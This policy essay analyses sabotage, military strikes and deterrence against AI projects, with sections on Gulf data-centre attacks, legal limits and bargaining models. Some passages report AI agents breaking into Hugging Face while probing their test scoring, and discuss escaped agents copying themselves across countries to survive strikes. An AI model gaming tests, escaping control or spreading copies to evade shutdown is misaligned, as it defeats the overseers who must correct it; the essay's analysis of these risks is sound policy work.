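The best evidence that sabotage could work is how concentrated AI development is. A leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that the developer can't easily hide them underground. Only a few suppliers make the best chips, so an attacker could also disrupt the chip supply. Delaney points out that an attacker might not have to destroy anything. If the American military believed someone had tampered with a model, it might not trust the model with weapons, which would take away much of the advantage China feared.

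Wildeford and Delaney reply that developers can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. Cyberattacks alone may not achieve much. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that even wars involving the leading cyber powers have produced few cyberattacks with severe, targeted effects. They published this in July 2025, a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so AI may since have made attackers more effective. But AI has also given defenders new tools, and nobody knows which side will benefit more.

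Successful attacks on data centres could slow AI development for a while, but they are unlikely to stop it permanently. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, which let a developer train an equally capable model with less compute. Engineers also make better chips and learn to spread training across several sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most capable systems without large data centres.

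Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this. They hope MAIM will hold for some years while governments develop ways to check on each other's projects. But if the compute needed for training falls as fast as the highest estimates Barnett cites, smaller, less visible data centres could do the same training before governments agree on anything.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a temporary delay could be worthwhile because researchers could use it to work on safety. They also think sabotage could backfire, because a state that expects to be fighting over AI may train its systems to defeat a powerful enemy, which could encourage the systems to seek power. They aren't sure how much difference this would make, since states would want AI that served their own interests anyway.

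### When only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how an AI company that expects sabotage could use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair flaws in its software, tighten physical security and watch its sites more closely. If these defenses worked well enough, cyberattacks and covert sabotage would fail, and a rival could threaten the project only with missiles.

That would remove all the milder steps meant to give both sides time to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. To keep its threat credible, the state might fire missiles at the building and risk nuclear war over a mistake. This could happen even with imperfect defences, if one worried state lacked the skill to get past them and saw no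 other way to protect itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that governments should agree not to harden their projects so heavily. They argue that if a state did so anyway and refused to explain itself, its rivals would at least have clear evidence of hostile intentions. That inference is hard to accept, because companies have good reasons to improve their security that have nothing to do with dominance. They need to keep out criminals and protect their weights from theft, and the same controls can help keep an agent inside its test environment. After the summer of 2026, a rival could easily mistake ordinary caution for preparing to race.

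A government that wants MAIM to work would have to advise its companies against the strongest cybersecurity, and Delaney includes this advice in his list of what supporters of MAIM might recommend. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and hostile governments to steal a dangerous model, and these thieves wouldn't have agreed to any rules about how to use it.

### Whether China would dare and America would back down

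China would probably be willing to launch a cyberattack, since states already launch them against each other. A missile strike would be much harder to justify. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most countries regard training AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as unacceptable. American officials also couldn't tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to Delaney. Even a cyberattack carries some nuclear risk, because America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to one that did enough damage.

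Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think a state might take that risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Delaney adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

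His estimate of 60 percent for Chinese attacks seems somewhat high, because the attacks would have to be ones China would dare to make and also delay the United States by six months. The attacks China would find easiest to order are the least likely to cause such a long delay. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are right, but nuclear deterrence developed only after the bombing of two cities had shown what the weapons did.

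The United States would then have to choose between slowing down and fighting back. Delaney argues that most Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than dominating the world, and China might agree to limit its own projects in return. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, or refuse to look weak. President Trump has already ruled out a slowdown, though he did so when nobody was attacking American data centres. A government can also always say it is slowing down for its own safety reasons, and nobody called it a surrender to China when OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026.

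Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a more basic difficulty with the threat. A country loses its project whether it gives in or carries on and is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* defines deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive, and concludes that MAIM in its present form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

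Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still be useful against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money and effort on defence, and it might choose less dangerous research methods if it knew which ones would provoke an attack. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage, but these effects would mostly delay the rival, which would keep trying. The threat deters more strongly if the rival fears something worse than losing the project, such as a war or the loss of its power stations, but this also increases the danger to everyone else.

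### Why an uncontrolled agent may ignore a threat

Threats work on someone who notices them, cares about the punishment and can change course. Generous, Cook and Pruet doubt that a capable AI system outside human control would meet these conditions. They argue that once such a system can copy itself and secure its own computers and electricity, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may lose their effect. They wrote their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, in November 2025 for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

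States can threaten a rival government because it has cities, citizens and an economy to protect. An AI agent with copies in ten countries may lose very little when someone destroys one copy, and it might have no concept of punishment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to understand how a test scored them, according to METR, and nothing suggests that a warning from the US government would have influenced them.

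A threat could do more harm if the agent understood it. Rendall and colleagues describe a situation in which people fear that an AI system will gain the upper hand and the system expects them to shut it down. Each side might then want to strike first, even if both would have preferred to cooperate. A public threat could lead such a system to hide or spread sooner. Current agents probably can't hide or spread well enough to escape for good, but this risk is a reason not to assume that stronger threats will always help.

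The government that hosts the developer is easier to influence than the AI agent. Before an AI system escapes, another state can threaten to sabotage the project unless the host requires tests, monitoring or a pause. The host wants to avoid the attack and has the legal power to order these measures, so this part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) might work even though the agent never learns of the threat.

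After an escape, threatening the host government makes much less sense. If the host can still shut the agent down, it will normally want to, and other governments can help most by telling it what they know. If it can't, punishing it won't help it do so. A threat could also lose the cooperation that players in RAND's exercise wanted from China once they knew they were facing an uncontrolled agent. A threat might be justified if the host was protecting the agent in the hope of profiting from it. The researcher Lukas Gloor, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, imagines an AI system offering copies of itself to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". That is speculative, but a government that accepted would be a much better target for deterrence than the system.

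Generous and colleagues recommend preparing for the agent itself rather than threatening it. They want the government to monitor for uncontrolled AI and study it on a machine isolated from any network. They also want teams and equipment ready before an escape, and more secrecy about how officials would detect and fight an escaped AI. Developers train models on public writing, including writing about how to catch misbehaving models, which Generous and colleagues compare to giving an enemy the war plans. All of these measures would need support in law, and unlike MAIM, none requires a rival's consent.

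### What governments have adopted

No government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, asked the Trump administration to include deterrence and limits on the spread of AI chips in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan instead has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. Four months later, Generous and colleagues still found it unclear where any state's red lines on AI were.

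A government may have secret plans to sabotage foreign AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think that preparing such attacks is part of a military cyber command's normal job. But a plan can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it, so secret preparation alone wouldn't amount to MAIM.

American experts have asked for a deterrence policy with almost the opposite aim to MAIM's. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Its ranking puts a national AI deterrence strategy first in importance, although the chapter on it is labelled tenth. The strategy would aim to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, whereas MAIM relies on the United States knowing that other states can sabotage it.

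Gekker and colleagues write that the United States hasn't said how it would respond to the theft of model weights or an attack on AI infrastructure, and that no office is in charge of deciding. They want a detailed internal policy, mostly classified, and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific. Responses could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. Independent researchers would first work out which responses are proportionate to which attacks and what existing law allows. The National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and several departments would then have to agree on a policy, and AI companies would need to know what help they would get and what the government expected of them.

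Only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the priorities, so the ranking is a limited guide to expert opinion. Some of the lead authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, though a deterrence strategy would benefit those companies less directly than most of the other proposals would. The gap the authors describe seems real. An adversary that steals model weights today can reasonably guess that the response will be mild, and Washington would have to improvise that response during the crisis.

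A firm American policy would make sabotage, and therefore MAIM, less likely. Wildeford and Delaney describe a tougher version in which the United States threatens massive retaliation, hardens its data centres and hides its progress. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules. However, it would give China strong reason to suspect that the United States was seeking dominance, and would remove China's milder options for responding.

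Gekker and colleagues are more cautious. They want responses strong enough to hurt but not so strong that they cause escalation, and they warn that publicly naming AI systems as strategic assets could show adversaries what to attack. A narrower policy could punish theft and sabotage in peacetime while offering China some way to check that an American project wasn't about to run out of control. China would then have less reason to consider sabotage, but American companies would have to let foreign inspectors see work they now keep secret even from their own government.

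## Military strikes on data centres

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (one of the few companies that rent out computing on an enormous scale). Although Iran was fighting an ordinary war and wasn't trying to stop an AI system, its strikes are the best available evidence of what happens when a state bombs data centres.

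### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran over its nuclear programme. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March its drones hit two AWS sites in the UAE, and another drone exploded near one in Bahrain. The blasts damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage.

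AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently. Two of the three zones in the UAE went offline at the same time. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that banking and payments failed. Ride sharing, food delivery and business software also failed, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

After losing the first zone in Bahrain, AWS advised customers there to move their work to other countries. Most had moved by April, when damage to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters story. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could no longer recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*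 (2026) reports.

Iran attacked Bahrain's data centres again in July. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, gives dates from the conflict monitor ACLED. Iranian forces hit a site at Askar, where the Bahraini telephone company Batelco houses AWS equipment, on 18 and 21 July, and a site at Zallaq on 22 and 24 July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have completely destroyed Amazon's data centre with cruise missiles. Satellite images confirmed damage at both sites but didn't show how much. Because AWS's Bahrain region had been offline since April, the July strikes may mostly have made repairs harder.

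By early August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region, including an Iranian one that American forces hit in response, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent. An insurance executive told CNN that data centres are essentially giant warehouses that nobody can do much to protect from bombs. The UAE seems to disagree, because it is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for its largest AI project. If those designs work, they will weaken an assumption behind MAIM that large AI projects can't hide from attack.

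### Why Iran attacked them

Iran gave several reasons for attacking Amazon's data centre in Bahrain. The Guards described the attack of 21 July as retaliation for American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet cited here only for what the Guards claimed. The Iranian government also said in a Telegram post that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) reports a similar claim that the Bahrain site supports the US military's use of AI.

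These claims have some basis. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. But the Pentagon hasn't disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations, and nothing published shows that the damaged buildings held military data. Iran probably had economic reasons too. It was also attacking refineries and tourist attractions, and early in the war the Guards published a list of 29 technology sites they planned to hit, including some owned by Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

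No public report seems to describe a government bombing a data centre to stop an uncontrolled agent or to keep a rival from building AGI. A government could hide a cyberattack for either purpose for years, but it would have trouble hiding a missile strike on a large commercial building. The complaint about military AI concerned a tool that American commanders were using on purpose, rather than an uncontrolled agent.

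The Gulf strikes show that cheap drones can disable a data centre. They provide very little evidence about whether a state would risk attacking one in a nuclear-armed country, because Bahrain and the UAE are small countries without nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war with their main ally.

### The Stokes report

The proposal that attracted the most attention in 2026 came from Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. His *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS on 27 August 2026, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting when it will arrive. It examines how the United States and China would behave while both pursue AGI, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both do.

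One of its nine recommendations is that American officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse "when and how" they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. In passages quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes writes that a state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He has warned that bombing, the most extreme option he discusses, would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed, and that such options raise the danger of military escalation.

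Several accounts turned this into a call for war. Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, summarised the idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese Data Centers* (2026), describes the report as suggesting strikes and then refers to "the recommendation". The entry is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but readers who see only the headline will miss both.

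Studying a strike doesn't commit a government to carrying one out. Officials might rehearse the decision and conclude that they should never strike, which would be a useful result. Still, the critics are partly right about the tone, because the exercise would test "when and how" to intervene, which assumes that the United States would intervene somehow. A better first question for the players would be whether it should intervene at all.

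Other parts of the report weaken the case for a strike. Stokes argues that a country with AGI wouldn't automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. He also thinks AGI hasn't so far been the main goal of China's AI community. And he admits that AGI might arrive gradually, with no moment anyone could observe. A president would then have to order an attack on a nuclear power without knowing whether AGI was years away or had already arrived.

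He also recommends diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. Theft would be far less dangerous than bombing and would give the United States its own AGI.

### China's reply

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the report "highly inflammatory" and said that talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It stressed that CNAS is close to the American government, citing the fact that Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for Indo-Pacific affairs, co-founded it. The newspaper warned that extreme ideas could become official policy when think tank staff return to government, and accused American media of ignoring the report.

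The comparison with terrorism is excessive for a document that proposes an exercise. The newspaper's argument about precedent is more convincing: if any country's supercomputers, chip plants and power grids can count as a strategic threat, every country's become targets. That includes American data centres, and the United States has far more to lose in an exchange of strikes because it owns most of the world's compute.

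The reply also shows a risk of discussing strikes in public. Chinese officials can't be sure that a former White House official is speaking only for himself, so they may treat a think tank's exercise as a sign of US plans. They could respond by hiding their largest projects, which would make inspection and warning harder. Keeping the exercise secret would avoid the headlines, but a leak would then look much worse.

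### Yudkowsky's airstrike

The best-known earlier proposal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a March 2023 essay for Time magazine, he argued that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and a limit on the compute anyone could use, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track sales of advanced chips. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

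"Rogue" here describes a data centre that breaks the ban, even though the AI system inside might be behaving well. Yudkowsky's strike would come after a long process in which most of the powerful states had agreed on a limit, published it and accepted it for themselves. The scenario in Stokes's report is almost the reverse, because the United States would attack China for coming close to something that the United States was also trying to build.

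An agreed ceiling also partly solves MAIM's red line problem. A government can count chips and measure electricity more easily than it can tell whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves without human help. A country that crossed a published ceiling would know what to expect.

The country most likely to be bombed is one that refused to join an international agreement on AI, and it could fairly say that other states had no right to make rules for it. Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. That follows if the alternative is human extinction, as he believes. But a strike that carries a one or two percent chance of nuclear war makes little sense to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is about the same. Disagreement about airstrikes is therefore mostly disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence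 is and whether a strike would prevent it.

### How much time a strike would buy

A researcher advised by Oscar Delaney built a quantitative model of attacks on American and Chinese compute. It estimates that even extensive attacks would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years.

The model's target is the effective compute a project needs to build either an AI that surpasses human AI researchers or a superintelligence. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as chips, so a developer that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles its effective compute. The model then forecasts how many chips each country will have and how they will be distributed among sites. It gives China about 9 percent of the world's compute at the time of the attack, down from about 14 percent, because it assumes the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and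 remote access. It also estimates how quickly algorithms improve, which depends partly on having compute for experiments. The delay is the difference between the dates on which a project reaches the target with and without the attack.

Destroying data centres alone does little to delay AI development. Even if an attacker eliminates 90 percent of a country's compute, new chips soon replace most of the loss, because each year's production is larger than the last. Destroying the most advanced chip and packaging plants, of which there are fewer than a dozen, would cause a peak delay almost ten times as long as destroying data centres alone. But attacking the plants works best early on, before anyone has strong evidence that AI is dangerous enough to justify it, because losing them hardly matters once the developer has installed the chips it needs.

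Attacking both the data centres and the factories stays effective for longer but adds little to the longest delay. The most effective scenario is a continuing campaign that destroys 90 percent of existing compute and then 90 percent of what the country adds each month, which in practice would be a long war. In the last year before superintelligence, no scenario in the model produced a delay of more than three years.

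The defender can also recover by taking over private data centres. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading laboratory, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories. After a weaker attack, such as a blockade of Taiwan's chip exports, the leading laboratory could have more compute than it would have had without the attack.

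A simple calculation shows why regrowth matters so much. It is only an illustration and leaves out most of what the model includes. Suppose an attack destroys a share *f* of a country's compute, and that what remains grows *g*-fold each year. The country regains its old level after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln(*g*)

| Share destroyed | Compute doubles each year | Compute triples each year | Compute quadruples each year |
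|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |

If compute grows threefold each year, losing 90 percent of it causes a delay of about 2.1 years. Losing 99 percent only doubles that delay.

The formula assumes that growth resumes from the capacity that survives the attack, as it might if the attack also crippled the chip factories or scared off investors. If the factories keep delivering chips as planned, the country regains its pre-attack capacity in about seven months. A year after the attack, it is about four months behind where it would have been, and after two years, about five weeks behind. This is why bombing data centres alone has so little effect in the model.

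Better algorithms shorten the delay further. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. Combined with threefold annual growth in chips, that would cut the 2.1 years to about one. This assumes the attack wouldn't slow research on algorithms, though it probably would to some extent.

The real delay could be longer than the model estimates, because the model assumes that the defender keeps racing and pays whatever rebuilding costs. After the Gulf strikes, some insurers refused to cover data centres in the region and some of their clients reconsidered their plans. Private investors might be just as nervous after an attack on Virginia or Inner Mongolia, and the government would have to replace their money. It might well do so if it thought the country's survival was at stake.

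The number of targets is a bigger obstacle. The model implies strikes on several dozen sites, each of which may contain many buildings, inside a country with nuclear weapons and air defences. China would find this especially hard, because it would have to hit more targets with forces that are less able to fight far from home. It would also damage the chip supply its own developers rely on. The country under attack wouldn't see strikes on that scale as limited, whatever the attacker said.

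The time gained by a strike may also be worth less than it appears. A state that wants a delay for safety research needs the other side to use it for the same purpose, but the bombed country is more likely to move its AI projects underground, put the military in charge and look for ways to win the next confrontation.

### Why copied weights could survive

A strike on a data centre could slow future training but might not stop a model that already exists. A finished model needs only a few chips to run, so a working copy might survive in another city after bombers destroy the building where the developer trained the model.

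The Gulf strikes give some idea of how an attack on data centres might work against an AI system. AWS customers in Bahrain had about a month between the loss of the first zone and the loss of the second, and most left in that time. These banks and shops had never planned for a missile attack. A developer expecting one would store copies elsewhere beforehand, and an uncontrolled agent trying to survive could do the same. But AWS permanently lost the data that customers had stored only in Bahrain. A strike can therefore stop an AI system if there is only one copy, the attacker knows where it is, and the attack does enough damage before anyone moves it.

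Those conditions might hold during training, when an unfinished model exists only inside one company, but the host state could then cut the power instead. Bombing would help only if the host refused to act, or if it had lost control of the building and couldn't get in. Once an agent has copies in several countries, the attacker would have to find and hit all of them, and each host could reasonably object that it was willing to switch off its own copies.

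A state could attack power stations or water supplies instead of data centres. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) includes both among the points where one country can weaken another's AI. Cutting off electricity to a whole region might stop copies of a model that nobody had located. It would also cut power to hospitals, and it wouldn't erase the copies, so the model could start again when the power returned.

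### When the law allows a strike

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state may also bomb a target on another state's territory if that state consents, so a government that had lost control of a data centre could lawfully ask an ally to destroy it.

Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may use force against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the *Caroline* case of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A rival's progress toward AGI isn't an attack, and the rival may never use the system to attack anyone, so on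 the usual reading a strike to stop that progress would be unlawful. The Bush administration argued in 2002 for acting against dangers before they had fully formed, but few other governments agreed.

Global Times referred to a "preemptive strike", but a strike on Chinese data centres before China had AGI would be preventive, which is harder to defend.

An uncontrolled agent that was killing people abroad would be a harder case. The damage might be as great as in an armed attack, but it is unclear whether an accident can count as one. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice asked whether Iran had laid a mine with the specific intention of harming American ships. Some lawyers would look only at the scale of the harm. Some states, including the United States, also claim a right to use force on the territory of a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop attacks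 from there. They have used this argument against terrorist groups, but many other states reject it.

Even on the most permissive view, force has to be necessary. A strike isn't necessary if a phone call to the developer would end the AI system's attack, so the contacts and warning lines described earlier are legally important as well as useful. The state carrying out the strike would need to show that it had asked the host state to act, or that there was no time to ask.

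A government might instead plead necessity under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, which excuse some unlawful acts when they are the only way to prevent a grave and imminent peril. The excuse doesn't cover breaches of the most basic rules of international law, which most lawyers think include the ban on aggression. If an agent threatened millions of lives, some government would probably strike anyway and argue about the law afterwards. The Security Council could authorise the strike first, but the data centre would quite likely be in the United States or China, and each has a veto.

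### Buildings with civilian and military users

Once a war has started, a separate set of rules governs what each side may attack. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions defines a lawful target as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, but states widely accept the definition as customary law.

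Data centres often serve both military and civilian users. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that they "don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'" The law has no middle category for such buildings, so if the military use of one meets the definition of a military objective, the whole building generally becomes a lawful target. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for making Gulf data centres serve its military.

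CNN wrote that Iran could "legitimately claim" data centres as military targets. That is too general, because the law requires each building to be assessed separately. A Pentagon contract with Amazon doesn't show that soldiers were using a particular site in Bahrain. On the usual view, economic damage isn't enough to justify a strike either. But the United States has long argued that an enemy's war-sustaining industries are lawful targets, which makes it awkward for Washington to object to such strikes.

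The attacker also has to compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, and must call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. Deaths and wrecked buildings clearly count. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data counts, and about how much weight to give harms such as bank customers being unable to pay for food or a clinic being unable to open its records. If data doesn't count, an attacker could wipe out a country's land registry and count only the damage to the building.

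A laboratory's training site would be difficult to justify as a target even in wartime. It might one day produce a model that designs weapons, but the law requires a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and that possibility hardly meets the standard. The case for a strike would be much stronger if the military was already using the site or had firm plans to.

The defending side also has a duty to keep military targets away from civilians as far as feasible. If armed forces run their AI systems in the same buildings that hold a country's bank records, those records are more likely to be lost in a war. A separate military data centre would reduce that risk, but it would cost more and be easier to find.

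## What pushes leaders toward negotiation or force

Bombing a data centre would be dangerous and usually unlawful, and it might gain only a few years. Leaders could still order it if they thought waiting would be worse. Political scientists have studied this choice for decades because it helps explain many older wars, and governments have faced a similar choice when rivals tried to build nuclear weapons.

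### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by settling on the likely result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight for all of it, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. A fight is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Splits that both prefer to fighting still exist if one side is much stronger, but they favour that side.

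An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides don't make such a deal. Fearon finds two good answers, one of which is private information. A government knows more than its rival about its own weapons and willingness to fight, and it has reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. If both players in the example are certain they will win, each demands at least $80 and no split can satisfy them. Talking may not help, because a bluffing government makes the same claims as one that isn't bluffing.

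States may also fight because one of them cannot commit itself to a deal. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. Its rival may prefer to fight now, even if it never expects an attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

AI makes the information problem worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A state that has secretly gained access to a rival's data centre also can't prove it without losing that access. In the Perry World House essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that faster development could therefore make relations more stable.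 But Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that rapid development is already making developers cut corners.

Better information also doesn't always prevent war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses Britain in the 1930s as an example. The British government was unsure at first how much Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it learned that his demands exceeded anything it would concede. Similarly, inspections or the planned US–China incident channel could clear up a false alarm about an AI project, but they might also confirm that the alarm was justified.

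### When a strike beats any deal

A simple model shows how the commitment problem can lead to war. It shortens Fearon's model, in which the dispute never ends, to two periods. Two states dispute something worth 1 in each period, such as influence over a region. One state's chance of winning a war will rise from *p*₁ in the first period to *p*₂ in the second. The other state, worried about this, can make a deal or strike in the first period. Fighting lowers the worried state's payoff by *c* in each period it fights. It values the second period at *d* times the first, and its strike has a chance *q* of stopping the rival's rise.

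Nobody can enforce a promise about the second period, so the model assumes that each state will then get a share equal to its chance of winning a war. The rising state can bargain only with the first period, and the most it can offer is everything. With that deal, the worried state gets

1 + *d*(1 − *p*₂)

If the worried state strikes, it can expect a share of 1 − *p*₁ in the first period, minus the cost of fighting. Its share in the second period is 1 − *p*₁ if the strike stopped the rise and 1 − *p*₂ if it didn't. In total, it gets

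(1 − *p*₁ − *c*) + *d*[*q*(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*₂)]

Subtracting the value of the deal from the value of the strike shows that striking beats any deal when

*dq*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) > *p*₁ + *c*

The left side is the average future loss a strike prevents. The right side is what the worried state gives up now by fighting instead of accepting everything its rival could offer.

Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will go from 0.2 to 0.9, and *d* is 0.9. The best possible deal is then worth 1.09 to the worried state.

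| Chance the strike works (*q*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Future loss prevented | Given up now | Value of striking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.32 | Strike |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.315 | 0.40 | 1.005 | Deal |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.02 | Deal |

A strike that is certain to work is worthwhile if the losses from war are fairly low, at 0.2. It is not worthwhile if it has only an even chance of working, or if the losses rise to 0.5. With losses of 0.2, the strike needs at least about a 63 percent chance of success. An attack on AI infrastructure might fall well short of that, since the estimates of delay in the previous section suggest that even extensive attacks would postpone superintelligence rather than prevent it.

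The result also depends on how long the loss would last. In Fearon's version, the states fight once and the winner keeps the prize forever, so a strike is worthwhile when *dp*₂ − *p*₁ exceeds *c*(1 − *d*)². With the numbers above, the left side is 0.61 and the right side is 0.002, and raising the cost of war to 0.5 hardly matters. A government that expects a rival with superintelligence to dominate it permanently may therefore accept a terrible war to prevent this.

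Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys part of the prize, so the loss still matters when the states look far ahead. If they care almost as much about the future as the present, a rise of 0.7 in the rival's chance of winning justifies war only if the war destroys less than about 41 percent of the prize. This assumption better fits a war between nuclear powers, which could destroy nearly everything they were fighting over.

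A lot then depends on how much AI would raise a rival's chance of winning. LawAI, which studies AI law and policy, argues that the winner of a race to AGI won't "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence still works. In that case *p*₂ may be only slightly higher than *p*₁, and a strike would make no sense. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem. The disagreement is largely about whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, which nobody can test.

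The model describes a rival state, but with an uncontrolled agent there may be nobody to bargain with. A state can accept a smaller share of influence in return for peace, but an agent trying to finish a task may have no use for a share of anything. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a confrontation in which an AGI can stay peaceful or seize control, and human authorities can trust it or strike. In its two stable outcomes, either both sides attack or neither does. This analysis could be useful for thinking about a future system that plans around its own survival, but nothing known about the agents that caused the 2026 intrusions suggests that they weighed such a choice.

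A government also has to know what is behind a threat before it can use the model. Players in RAND's exercise chose very different policies depending on whether they blamed China or an uncontrolled AI agent.

### How governments dealt with nuclear programmes

Governments that feared a rival would soon have nuclear weapons have often had to decide whether to attack its facilities while it still had none. Four cases show how they weighed the chance of success, the damage a war would do and the danger of waiting.

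#### China, 1963–64

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear bomb would be a grave danger, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would act against China's programme or tolerate an American attack on it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wasn't interested. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

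Opinion in Washington changed over the following year. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't greatly alter the balance of power and that a strike would gain a few years at best. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China carried out its first test on 16 October.

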